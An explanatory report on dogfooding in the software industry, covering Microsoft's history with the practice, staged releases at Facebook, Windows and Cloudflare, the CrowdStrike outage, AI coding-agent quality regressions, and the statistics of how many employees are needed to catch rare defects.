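# Dogfooding in the software industry: what employees' use of unreleased products catches and misses

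## What dogfooding is and how it became normal practice

Dogfooding is a firm's use of its own product for real work, usually before customers can get it. A company is dogfooding when it moves its staff to next month's version of its mail program, and so is a team that writes an operating system on computers running that system. The word is short for "eating your own dog food", a phrase that spread from Microsoft through the software industry in the 1990s. Firms dogfood for several reasons, but the most important for this report is the hope that employees will find defects and get them fixed before anyone outside runs into them. AI companies now use their new models in the same way, sometimes for months before release, so evidence from earlier dogfooding is relevant to them too.

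Programmers write a program as source code, which a compiler turns into a version that a computer can run, called a build. Cusumano and Selby (1997) observed Microsoft for two and a half years and described its daily routine in *How Microsoft Builds Software*. A programmer took a private copy of some source code, changed it, made a private build to try the change, and then "checked in" the change to the shared master copy by a fixed hour, such as 2 or 5 p.m. The check-in included an automatic test for regressions, which are things that worked in an earlier version but no longer do. A designated "build master" then compiled the whole master copy into that day's build. Anyone whose change stopped the compilation had to fix it at once.

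### How it differs from testing, trial releases and brand loyalty

Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2011), a blog entry on the company's jargon, defines dogfooding as using the product you are working on "in production", meaning for real work. For the Windows team, this meant installing a recent build of Windows on their own computers. A tester opens a program to examine it, while someone dogfooding opens it to get something else done, and the two can run into quite different defects. Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding* quotes an example from the programmer Joel Spolsky, whose firm was, he thought, about three weeks from shipping a website builder called CityDesk. His team had pulled down every menu and checked that it worked. When he took a build home and tried to make a site with it, he immediately hit several bugs that stopped him completely.

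Most large firms use both dedicated testing and dogfooding. Microsoft had 140 testers alongside 200 developers for the first release of Windows NT, its operating system for business computers, according to *Windows*, a talk by one of NT's engineers (Lucovsky, 2000). Every afternoon at four, about 100 machines began a stress test. Staff also used NT in their ordinary work, which makes it hard to say afterwards which problems were found by testing and which by everyday use.

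Alpha releases are early pre-release versions and beta releases are later ones. In this reference, both go to people outside the firm unless the text says otherwise. According to Cusumano and Selby, Microsoft's beta sites included computer makers, other software companies and ordinary users. In a canary release, the maker gives a new version to a small share of its real customers and watches for trouble before the rest receive it. It relies mainly on telemetry, the usage and failure data that a program sends back to its maker. Many firms arrange these groups in rings that receive a new build in turn, from the developers outwards to the public, with dogfooding in the inner rings.

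Dogfooding is different from loyalty to the company's brand. Writing in *InfoWorld* in 2003, Tom Yager dismissed two examples of brand loyalty as irrelevant: car dealers who make their salespeople drive the brand they sell, and Coca-Cola's ban on Pepsi in its offices. Those salespeople drive finished cars, and nobody expects them to report faults. Yager took Microsoft's use of Windows more seriously because its project leads were free to choose something else.

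### From typewriters to Windows NT

The practice is older than its name. On 1 February 1980 Apple's president, Mike Scott, sent the whole company a memo, *No More Typewriters*, which immediately stopped all typewriter purchases and set a goal of having no typewriters at Apple by 1 January 1981. Staff who gave up theirs for an Apple II computer with the Apple Writer program would get first priority on Apple's new high-performance systems. Scott also wanted a rival firm's word processor removed from the building as soon as possible. "Let's prove it inside before we try and convince our customers," he wrote. He wanted Apple's own offices to show that word processing could replace the typewriter, and he did not mention defects.

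The phrase has several possible origins. Harrison (2006), in *Eating Your Own Dog Food*, an editorial in the magazine *IEEE Software*, offered two: television commercials in which the actor Lorne Greene fed Alpo dog food to his own dogs, and a story that the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of dog food at each annual shareholders' meeting. Harrison presented the Kal Kan story as hearsay and did not choose between the two.

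The term's entry into software is better documented. In 1988 Paul Maritz, a Microsoft manager, was in charge of LAN Manager, a product for networking personal computers that had no customers, while a rival, Novell, led the market. He sent an email saying that Microsoft would have to "eat our own dogfood and test the product ourselves", as Caplan-Bricker (2013) quotes it in *The New Republic*. The email thus already treated using the product and testing it as one activity. Maritz told the story on a podcast in 2025, and GeekWire reports that he got the phrase from Jim Harris, Microsoft's first head of sales to computer makers, who used to ask after presentations, "Yes, but will the dogs eat the dog food?" Harris was asking whether customers would want the product. Maritz had no customers, so he applied the phrase to his own staff, who had to stand in for them. An engineering leader, Brian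 Valentine, then set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the term remained in use.

Maritz was recalling events from 37 years earlier, but the email and the server also appear in the 2013 account. GeekWire also suggests that dogfooding helped Microsoft overtake Novell, but it offers no evidence, so the claim should carry little weight.

Microsoft had reasons to be receptive to dogfooding. *Beyond the Waterfall* (Cusumano and Smith, 1995), a working paper on the company's methods, describes product recalls, very late projects and too many bugs that reached customers. The first Word for Windows, begun in 1984, missed its original schedule estimate by 500%. From 1988–89, Microsoft's teams gradually adopted a more structured way of working, centred on frequent builds. Frequent builds made dogfooding far easier, because employees can only use an unfinished product if someone regularly assembles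 its parts into a version that runs.

Dave Cutler, who led the development of Windows NT, took the idea furthest. His team began coding in February 1989 on machines running OS/2, which Microsoft had developed with IBM. Cutler called OS/2 "abysmal" and said the team could not wait to get off it, according to an interview summarised in Thurrott's *Dave Cutler Talks NT, Cairo, and More*. In February 1991 he insisted that the developers work on NT's own daily builds, an arrangement known as self-hosting. "We're going to run on the program we build," he told them, according to *Showstopper!*, G. Pascal Zachary's history of the project. The early builds were rough. A programmer who had spent years running unreleased operating systems guesses that they could do "not a lot" in a review of Zachary's book, *Windows NT peeking into the cradle* (jmmv.dev, 2023).

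Thurrott's *Programming Windows* describes what followed the order during the rest of that year. In March the build lab, where a few engineers assembled everyone's changes, also moved to NT, so Microsoft was now building NT on NT. A graphical version replaced one that had only a command line. Networking and shared servers arrived in mid-August, after which a single server crash affected everyone on the team.

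A developer's mistake now kept colleagues from working that day, and they knew who to blame. Larry Osterman, who worked on NT, recalls in *It's on the whiteboard*, a Microsoft blog entry, that the old way of checking in changes failed as the team grew from about 20 developers to a couple of hundred. The team went days without a good build. They tried shaming people who broke it, and Osterman himself had to wear goat horns, but this didn't work. Eventually Cutler moved into the build lab and anyone who broke the build had to explain why to him in person, which Osterman found far more effective.

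Suffering from one another's mistakes kept a small team careful, but Lucovsky's figures show that in a large team it mostly wasted time. He estimated that even the best developers check in a mistake at least twice a year that stops the system from compiling or running. With 200 developers, that comes to about one such mistake a day, which takes 20 minutes to repair. Windows 2000 had 1,400 developers, who each made about four a year. That came to about 15 a day, which took more than ten hours to repair. By then, a single mistake could hold up 5,000 people.

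The people involved believed the order made NT better, and Thurrott contrasts NT with Cairo, a rival Microsoft project whose team did not run on its own code and never finished its product. The comparison is suggestive but weak. The account of Cairo's failure comes from Cutler, who was its competitor, and he also blames a lack of focus and promised features that never arrived. NT itself shipped in July 1993, three years later than planned, according to Lucovsky. It also had testers, stress tests and unusually careful written designs, and no one has separated their effect from that of dogfooding.

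### What firms want from it

Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a free program for running websites, lists the usual benefits of dogfooding in *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism*. Using Drupal on one's own site provides evidence that it works, turns up bugs, and gives developers a strong incentive to fix them. People tend to mention these benefits together, but a firm can achieve one while missing another.

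Early defect reports depend on how many people use the product, how varied their work is, and whether they speak up about problems. Who they are doesn't matter much, since a crash is as informative when it happens to an accountant as when it happens to a programmer. Getting these reports was at least part of Maritz's aim.

Making developers live with their own mistakes mainly serves to motivate them. A developer who already knows about a crash learns nothing from running into it twice a day, but will probably fix it sooner. This works only if the person affected can fix the problem, or at least pester someone who can. A column published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, describes a group of system administrators who all had to run their employer's newest operating system. When a user reported a fault, they tended to believe it, usually because they had already met it themselves.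 The writer approved of the rule but admitted that he could not prove it had improved the software.

The aim of Scott's memo was to produce evidence for customers, and Microsoft moved its own email from Unix to its Exchange product for the same reason, once people began to ask about it. Yager's remark about freedom to choose raises a problem for this use of dogfooding. An order like Cutler's is a good way to find defects because it puts everyone on the new build, but it gives customers little evidence of the product's quality because the staff had no choice. Employees can also use a product to show loyalty without finding any bugs. By 2013, Caplan-Bricker wrote, dogfooding was as much about "keeping up appearances" as about removing flaws, and technology reporters noticed when Google's Eric Schmidt used a BlackBerry instead of a phone running Google's own Android.

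Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker of the time, missed all three. Hall (2010), in *Eating Your Own Dogfood*, recalls that the managers responsible for its version of the Unix operating system did their own work on other systems, and that a senior one admitted to hating Unix. Digital also sold customers a complex new file system, the part of an operating system that stores and finds data, without ever running it on the machines its engineers relied on. When somebody asked why, Hall writes, the incredulous answer was "What if the file system lost data?" The engineers' refusal to use the file system was fairly alarming evidence about the product, but the customers never saw it.

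### Five conditions

Internal use keeps a defect from reaching customers only if five things happen:

1. Employees run the version that contains the defect.
2. Something they do with it triggers the defect.
3. Somebody notices that something has gone wrong.
4. A report reaches a person who can act on it.
5. The firm repairs the defect before release.

Digital's file system failed at the start because no engineer depended on it. An evening of real use immediately triggered the important defects in CityDesk that menu checks had missed.

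Another of Hall's stories from Digital illustrates nearly everything on the list. The company was about to begin a field test, a trial at customers' sites, of new installation software, and had already made the tapes. Hall tried to install the software for his own use and could not. He first suspected his own machine, and might have looked no further. Instead he read the installation script and found that it could never have run from beginning to end. The engineer responsible assured Hall that he had tested the software, then admitted to making "one little change" afterwards. He had therefore tested a different version from the one on the tapes. Hall does not record whether Digital remade the tapes in time, so it is unclear whether customers received the broken version.

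Internal use stops a defect only if all five conditions hold, so modest losses at each one add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds four times in five when the earlier ones have held. Internal use would then stop 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of all defects, or about a third. Strength in one condition also doesn't make up for failure in another. A firm that doubles the number of employees on a new build is more likely to have one of them trigger a given defect, but that doesn't help if nobody reads the report.

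## How a new version reaches employees, and what never passes through them

Large firms release software in stages, and their own staff are among the first to get it. Facebook described its stages in unusual detail, for its phone apps in 2016 and its website in 2017. The two processes differ a good deal, mainly because a mistake on a website is much easier to undo than one in a phone app.

### Facebook's website

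For years Facebook updated its website three times a day, and engineers asked for particular changes to go into each update. By 2016 they were finishing more than 1,000 changes a day, and the weekly update, which included all the remaining changes, could contain 10,000. Coordinating these updates took too much manual work, so the company switched to releasing a batch of tens to hundreds of changes every few hours. Facebook explains what happens to each batch in an engineering article.

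The batch of changes must first pass automated tests. It then goes live for Facebook's employees, who receive it just by using the site. If the batch has introduced a regression, an alert can block the release at this point, and engineers also have an emergency stop button. Otherwise the batch moves on to 2% of the live site, where engineers watch for unusual cases that the tests and the employees may have missed. After that everyone gets it, and a tool called Flytrap gathers users' problem reports and looks for anomalies.

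The whole process takes a few hours, and employees have the new version to themselves for only part of that time. That is long enough to discover that a common page no longer loads, but not to find a defect that appears only after someone has left a page open for days. Employees don't have to be especially observant, because the alerts work even if nobody writes a report.

Facebook could keep this stage so short because it controls its own servers and can restore the previous version. It also keeps many changes behind feature flags, remote switches that turn a feature on or off for chosen users of the same build. If a new feature causes problems, Facebook can switch it off without changing the rest of the release.

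Feature flags make it harder to know what employees have tried. If a feature's flag is off, its code can go through the employee stage without any employee running it. People first use the feature when someone turns the flag on, so employees try it before customers only if the company turns it on for them first.

### Facebook's phone apps

Rossi, Shibley and colleagues explain why phone apps need more caution in *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (2016). Facebook has to ship the whole app at once, Apple reviews each new iPhone version, and users decide for themselves when to update. Facebook needs the distributor's help to withdraw a bad version, so it does this only in the rarest cases. Employees therefore get each new version days before the public does.

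For the iPhone, the cycle in 2016 began every other Sunday at 6 p.m., when release engineers copied the master code to create a release branch. Developers kept adding new work to the master code, while the release branch received only the changes those engineers approved.

The first five days were for stabilising the app. Employees received three new builds a day. Developers had to justify each fix they wanted included, and the release engineers were likely to refuse any that depended on many other changes or altered a core component such as networking. They accepted cosmetic improvements only in the first two or three days.

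Then the code froze and a three-day soak period began, a stretch of use without new features meant to let remaining defects appear. The release engineers accepted fixes only for launch-blocking issues, which are defects serious enough to delay the release. On the second Monday Facebook sent the app to Apple, and it reached the public later that week.

The soak mattered because it was the only time employees spent a few days on more or less the app that customers would receive. In the five days before it, there were three builds a day, so each was current for only about eight hours, and any late fix could bring in a new defect. An employee who used the app happily on Tuesday was using something noticeably different from Friday's version. If the team couldn't finish safely in time, it cancelled the release and held everything over for the next one. That had happened once in the previous nine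 months.

Android followed a similar cycle lasting one week, with the freeze on Thursday and the public release starting the following Monday. It relied much more on outside testers, partly because Facebook's staff tended to prefer iPhones. Each day, several tens of thousands of outside users received an alpha version built from the master copy, and about 3 million received a beta built from the release branch, although Facebook's article a year later gives the number of Android beta testers as only about 1 million. The finished version went to 20% of users, then 50%, then 100% over three days, and the team checked its stability after each increase.

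The alpha came straight from the master copy, so its users could receive a change before the release branch containing it existed. On Android, therefore, some people outside the company received changes at least as early as the employees who used the release builds.

### The Windows rings

While developing Windows 10, Microsoft divided its users into "rings", groups that received new builds in turn. Gabe Aul, whose team handled feedback from early users, described the rings in *We’re rolling out our first new build to the Windows Insider Program* (2014). Each day's build went automatically to the "Canary ring", people in the Windows group who wanted the newest code first. Despite the name, this was not a canary release, because the people in the ring were employees. If the build proved stable enough, it went to the rest of the Windows group, and then to tens of thousands of people across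 Microsoft. The Windows Insiders received it last. They were members of the public who had signed up to try unfinished versions and could choose between a fast and a slow ring.

The build that Insiders received on 21 October 2014 had reached the Canary ring about a week and a half earlier. Some of its code was several weeks older than that.

Microsoft moved a Windows build out to the next ring of users only when it met the company's criteria. In *Frequency and predictability of builds for Windows Insiders* (2015), Aul estimated that the Canary ring, made up of the most eager employees, saw two to three times as many builds as the next ring, because his colleagues caught problems there and held builds back. Taken literally, his estimate means that between half and two-thirds of builds never got past the Canary ring.

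Published figures on how much an internal stage stops are rare, so this one is useful, but it is rough. Aul qualified it with "probably", and it counts builds rather than defects. One bad crash is enough to hold back a build containing hundreds of sound changes, and skipping a build matters little when another arrives the next day.

Holding builds back frustrated Insiders, who by March 2015 had waited more than 40 days for a new one and were complaining to Aul on Twitter. He conceded that Microsoft had probably been too conservative, but warned that faster builds would contain more bugs. Builds that got through the internal rings could still have known faults, which Microsoft evidently thought acceptable for volunteers. It released the October build with a published list of them, including a possible system crash when someone undocked a computer connected to two external monitors.

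Microsoft set more explicit requirements for its server products. According to *How Microsoft Eats Its Own Dogfood* (Bekker, 2002), a new server program had to run for two weeks with 99.9% uptime on a separate internal network, managed by the product team, before it could enter beta. That allows about 20 minutes of downtime. The program then had to run reliably for a week on a 6,000-user network before Microsoft started moving it into the main corporate one. An uptime rule is easy to apply, but it only measures whether the server is running, so a mail server that stayed up while filing messages in the wrong folder would pass.

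Firms still use much the same sequence, although some names have changed. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Insider Channels* (2020) announced that "channels" would replace the Insider rings. According to Microsoft's documentation, the fast ring became the Dev Channel and the slow ring became the Beta Channel. A Release Preview Channel offers nearly finished versions.

Cloudflare's network carries and protects the traffic of many websites. According to the company's *Code Orange* (2025), new software handles employees' traffic first and then a growing share of customers' traffic, starting with non-paying customers. If the monitoring system detects a problem, it reverses the release automatically. In 2019 the employee stage was one network location, labelled DOG, that only Cloudflare's staff passed through. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, the company's John Graham-Cumming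 wrote that DOG frequently caught problems before the code handled any customer's traffic, though he gave no figures. The outage came from a kind of change that did not go through DOG.

### Updates that skip the employees

The best-known failure of this kind happened at CrowdStrike, a security company. Its main product, Falcon, includes a sensor, a program that runs deep inside the operating system on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that made Windows crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

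CrowdStrike dogfooded its software. The company explains in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) that it sent customers two kinds of update by different routes. A new version of the sensor went through automated and manual testing, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The update of 19 July was of the other kind, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content. These files specified which patterns of behaviour the sensor should look for. A program called the Content Validator checked each file before the company published it. The review describes no stage at which employees used the files first, and customers could not hold them back.

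CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the defect as a mismatch between one type of pattern, which had 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to look up the missing value. On 19 July, a pattern required a specific match in that field for the first time. The sensor tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

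Earlier checks had missed the miscount for the same reason. The automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March also passed, and four earlier patterns of the same type worked normally on customers' machines. The validator didn't catch the miscount either, because it was also based on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

Employees had therefore already run the faulty code. It was part of sensor version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released to all customers in February 2024 after its usual procedure, including dogfooding. Staff and customers then ran it for nearly five months without trouble because nothing they received used the 21st field. In terms of the five conditions, employees had the version with the defect, but nothing triggered it. CrowdStrike then sent the file that could trigger it by the route that left employees out.

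Internal use of that file would almost certainly have prevented the outage. The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of an ordinary exchange between programs, so an employee's Windows computer would have failed soon after receiving the file. But a handful of test machines would have failed just as quickly, and so would the computers of the first few hundred customers in a canary release. The case is strong evidence for trying an update on a small number of computers first, but much weaker evidence that those computers have to be employees'.

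CrowdStrike's remedy fits this reading. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company should send these files to its own staff first, then release them in increments, as it already did with the sensor. In its analysis, CrowdStrike promises canary testing followed by release to successively wider rings, with a pause at each to collect telemetry. The company also gives customers control over when they receive the files. The analysis does not specify whether the first ring will consist of employees.

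Security companies have good reason to let such updates bypass the usual release process, because attackers move quickly. Cloudflare's firewall, a filter that blocks attacks on websites, depends on rules that its engineers update constantly. They handled 476 requests to change the rules in the 60 days before the outage of July 2019, about one every three hours. Software took hours or days to go from DOG to the rest of the world, but firewall rules skipped that process by design and reached every machine within seconds.

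On 2 July 2019 a Cloudflare engineer released a rule containing a badly written search pattern. It used up the processors that handled web traffic across the company's whole network, and customers were offline for 27 minutes. The rule was running in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the machines still had to evaluate it. Although the rule wasn't urgent, Cloudflare's procedure allowed it to go worldwide at once. Graham-Cumming lists that procedure among the causes, and he promised to release non-urgent rules in stages while keeping a fast route for responding to active attacks.

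The bad rule reached Cloudflare's staff at the same moment as everyone else. This made matters worse because the engineers' login system ran on Cloudflare's own network, so they could not get into the control panel and had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. Dogfooding protects customers only when employees get a change early enough for someone to stop it. If employees get it at the same time as customers, the firm may lose its own tools during the outage.

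Six years later Cloudflare had two more outages with a similar origin. On 18 November 2025 an automatic update to the data Cloudflare uses to recognise bots disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December a change to a security tool cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Both were changes to configuration, the settings and data that control how software behaves. Cloudflare acknowledged that it had not applied its staged method, which starts with employees, to changes of this kind. In a May 2026 follow-up to *Code Orange*, the company reported that most internal configuration changes now go out in steps and are reversed automatically if something breaks.

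Both companies released software carefully but data quickly. CrowdStrike stresses in its review that its pattern files are "not code", which is true, but they were still unsafe because new data can make old code run in ways it never has before. A firm that wants its employees to get changes before customers do has to treat rules, settings and flags as releases too, and accept some delay.

### Upgrading from beta to beta

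Employees can run the right version of a product but reach it by an upgrade path that ordinary customers don't take. Tony Scott became Microsoft's chief information officer in 2008, after holding the same job at Disney. As a customer, he had been disappointed by how little Microsoft could tell him about what an upgrade would be like, and he learned the reason after he joined. "We never historically went from production bits to production bits," he said in an interview, *Microsoft CIO Tony Scott* (2008). Microsoft's staff had moved through a series of betas, while most customers go directly from one finished version to the next.

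Bekker's 2002 report describes how Microsoft planned to move its employees to a new version of Exchange, its mail server program. About 15,000 employee mailboxes would be on the new version during the second beta, and all 70,000 by the release candidate, the last stage before the finished product. This was an impressive commitment to finding defects in Exchange, but it meant that Microsoft would have no mailboxes left on the old version by the day the finished one appeared. None of its employees could then make the upgrade that customers were about to make, from the old version to the finished one.

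Some of the code in an upgrade runs only once, to convert stored data, carry over settings and remove old components. Suppose the first beta creates a settings file that the finished program needs, and a programmer later deletes the step that creates it. Every employee who installed the first beta still has the file, so the finished program works for them, but it fails for a customer who upgrades directly from the previous version. Having more employees install the first beta wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all have the file.

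Customers also upgrade from many different versions. Rossi and colleagues point out that phone users update when they like, so several versions of the Facebook app are always in use at once. Employees who take three builds a day are rarely more than a day behind, so they make many small upgrades and almost never a large one.

Scott wanted to keep the betas but have some parts of the company wait for the finished product and upgrade as customers do. In the interview, he didn't mention any particular defect that had reached customers because of this gap, and he mostly complained that Microsoft couldn't advise its customers from experience. The interview is therefore good evidence that a whole category of use was missing, but it doesn't show how much harm resulted.

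### When employees run a different build

AI companies have had a related problem, with employees using a slightly different version of the product from the one on sale. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by reading files, editing code and running commands. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three separate changes.

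| Change | Live (2026) | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Limits on the length of the agent's messages | 16 to 20 April | Poorer coding |

The changes affected different users at different times, and two of them were live at the same time for 12 days, so the result looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not easily tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither employees' use nor its evaluations (standard sets of test tasks) reproduced the problems at first.

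The change of 26 March contained a defect. The agent writes out its reasoning as it works, and this normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a long enough pause, the copy expires and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. To make resuming cheaper, Anthropic decided that when a user came back after more than an hour, the program would remove the old reasoning once and then carry on as normal.

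Instead, after one long break, the program removed the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was working on a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. Because the conversation kept changing, the servers could not reuse their cached copy, and Anthropic believes this is why some users also reached their usage limits sooner.

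The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic describes this as a corner case, but it seems a little more common than that, since programmers, presumably including Anthropic's, take breaks for lunch and meetings. Two unrelated changes also hid the bug from the people looking for it. One was a server-side experiment with message queuing that ran only for internal users. The other changed how the program displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external builds. Finding the cause took more than a week.

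Lowering the default effort was a different sort of mistake. The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and more thinking generally gives better results. At the high setting, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users why in a message inside the program. Users could change it back, but most didn't, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. After more complaints, the company reversed the decision and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

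In this case, the program did what Anthropic intended, and tests had measured the loss of quality before release. The company misjudged how much its customers would mind. Putting every employee on the public build might have produced some complaints, but there was no defect for them to find.

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so before releasing it Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no problems, and Anthropic's evaluations showed no regression. The instruction went out with the model on 16 April. During a later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

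This loss of quality was unintended and small, and as far as Anthropic's account goes, nothing masked it. An employee whose agent does slightly worse on some tasks can't know that last month's version would have done better. A broad evaluation can detect a difference of that size because it runs the same tasks with and without the instruction. Weeks of ordinary use don't provide that comparison, however many people take part.

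One of the remedies Anthropic promised is that a larger share of its staff will use "the exact public build" of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features. This is sensible, but it would not necessarily have exposed the bug of 26 March. The message-queuing experiment ran on the servers, so an employee using the public build could presumably still have been part of it. The display change also hid the bug in external builds. When much of a product runs on the maker's servers, two people with the same program on their computers can still be using different versions of the product.

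OpenAI went further when it investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, all employees, not only the Codex team, would use exactly the same setup as outside traffic until the company considered the investigation resolved. This rule covers differences on the servers that a rule about the build alone would miss. OpenAI also audited the feature flags it used to introduce infrastructure changes.

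OpenAI planned to do this only for the length of an investigation. A good reason not to make it permanent for everyone is that employees who use only what customers have can't try the next version before customers get it. If they get the public build on release day, they run into its defects when customers do, so their reports can speed up fixes but can't keep the defects from reaching customers. Anthropic promised to move a larger share of its staff, but not everyone, to the customers' version, which leaves some people on the newer one. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promised soak periods and gradual releases, which would give employees on the customers' version some time with each change before most customers get it.

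## How likely a given number of employees is to meet a defect

Once employees have a build that contains a defect, at least one of them has to trigger it. The chance of this depends on how many of them use the build and how often the defect strikes. Suppose it strikes each user with probability p during the trial, and what happens to one user has no bearing on what happens to another. One user escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n users escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them meets the defect is therefore:

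1 − (1 − p)^n

Programmers use the same formula to decide how often to repeat a test that fails only sometimes. If a test fails one time in ten, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one failure, according to the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), and it takes 44 runs to raise the chance above 99%.

Many defects are much rarer than that. A defect that affects 1 user in 10,000 would reach 100,000 people at a firm with a billion customers, but in a trial with 1,000 employees there is only about a 10% chance that at least one employee will meet it. The chance rises to 86% with 20,000 employees, and reaching 99% would take about 46,000.

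Even with an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 employees meets the defect, the firm may still miss it, because the expected number of cases is only two. An engineer who gets two reports from different offices and can't reproduce either will easily dismiss them as flukes. Some employees who hit the defect won't report it. If only one in ten does, the chance that the firm receives any report falls to 18%.

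### What a trial without failures rules out

A trial in which nobody meets a defect limits how common the defect can be, though it doesn't prove that the defect is absent. The chance of a clean trial, (1 − p)^n, falls below 5% when p is higher than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: when n independent users have met no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for groups of more than 30.

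For 20,000 employees, the limit is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. At that rate, the defect could still affect 150,000 of a billion customers. To lower the limit to 1,000 customers, the firm would need three million employees to use the product without any of them meeting the defect.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to program runs rather than to users. Showing that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. The calculation assumes that whoever chooses the runs knows exactly how people will use the program.

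Employees in a real trial always complain about something, so the rule is most useful when applied to one kind of failure at a time. For example, a firm might note that none of its 20,000 employees lost a file.

### Who takes part can matter more than how many

These results apply to customers only if p is the same for them as for employees, and often it is not. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed a way to describe the differences. His "operational profile" lists what a program's users do with it and how often they do each thing. Musa (1999) gave the example of a telephone service that forwards calls. For customers without a pager, answered voice calls made up 18% of its operations, unanswered voice calls 17%, and faxes 15%.

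In 1993 Musa set out the method step by step, with the aim of concentrating testing on the operations people use most so that limited testing would improve reliability as much as possible. Miranda and Bertolino (2017), drawing on this work in *An assessment of operational coverage*, note that the same program can be much more reliable for some users than for others. Any reliability estimate based on a sample of uses therefore depends on the profile from which the sample was drawn. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) applies this condition to conclusions from random tests, and it applies equally to employees' everyday work. For dogfooding, the profile has to cover people's equipment and settings as well as their tasks.

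Employees can miss a defect that affects many customers if they own different phones. For example, a firm might have a billion customers, 20,000 employees, and a defect that affects 1 in 1,000 owners of cheap phones and nobody else. If 40% of customers own cheap phones, the defect affects 400,000 of them. If only 0.5% of employees own cheap phones, only 100 employees could meet the defect, and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%.

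A random sample of 250 customers would include about 100 cheap phones, and so would have the same 10% chance of meeting the defect as the 20,000 employees. Hiring another 20,000 people with a similar mix of phones would raise the employees' chance to only 18%, whereas persuading 2,900 of the existing staff to switch to cheap phones would raise it to 95%.

The rule of three also gives a misleading limit here. If none of the 20,000 employees meets the defect, the rule appears to show that it affects at most 150,000 customers, well below the true figure of 400,000. The rule should use only the 100 employees with cheap phones. That gives a limit of 3%, or 12 million of the 400 million customers who own one, so the firm has learned very little about these customers from the trial.

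A firm can reweight results from testers or beta users by each group's share of real use, much as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes for tests of AI systems. But reweighting doesn't make a group of 100 people any more likely to meet a defect, and it can't make up for a group that has no members in the test.

### Many rare defects and a few common ones

How much a trial can catch also depends on how often typical defects cause failures, and firms rarely publish enough data to work this out. The best-known figures come from a 1984 paper by Edward Adams of IBM. He analysed design errors that customers had reported in the company's software from 1975 to 1980 (Ladkin, *Taking Software Seriously*, 2005). He examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each one to its origin (Cobb and Mills, *Engineering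 Software under Statistical Quality Control*, 1990). IBM charged customers by how much they used their machines, so Adams also had data on usage (Jones, *What do we know about software reliability?*, 2020). He could therefore estimate the average number of years of use between failures caused by a given defect.

The first three columns below give the averages that Cobb and Mills report for the nine products. The last column, added here as an illustration, gives the chance that 500 years of use would trigger a particular defect. A thousand employees would build up that much use in six months, and 20,000 in about nine days.

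| Average years of use between failures | Share of defects | Share of failures | Chance of at least one failure in 500 years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% | 27% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 63% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% | 96% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% | over 99% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% | over 99% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% | over 99% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% | over 99% |

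The chances in the last column assume that failures occur randomly at a steady average rate. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use this model for a program that no longer changes and whose users keep the same habits. If a defect causes a failure every T years of use on average, the chance of at least one failure in 500 years of use is 1 − e^(−500/T). This is the earlier formula with years of use in place of the number of users.

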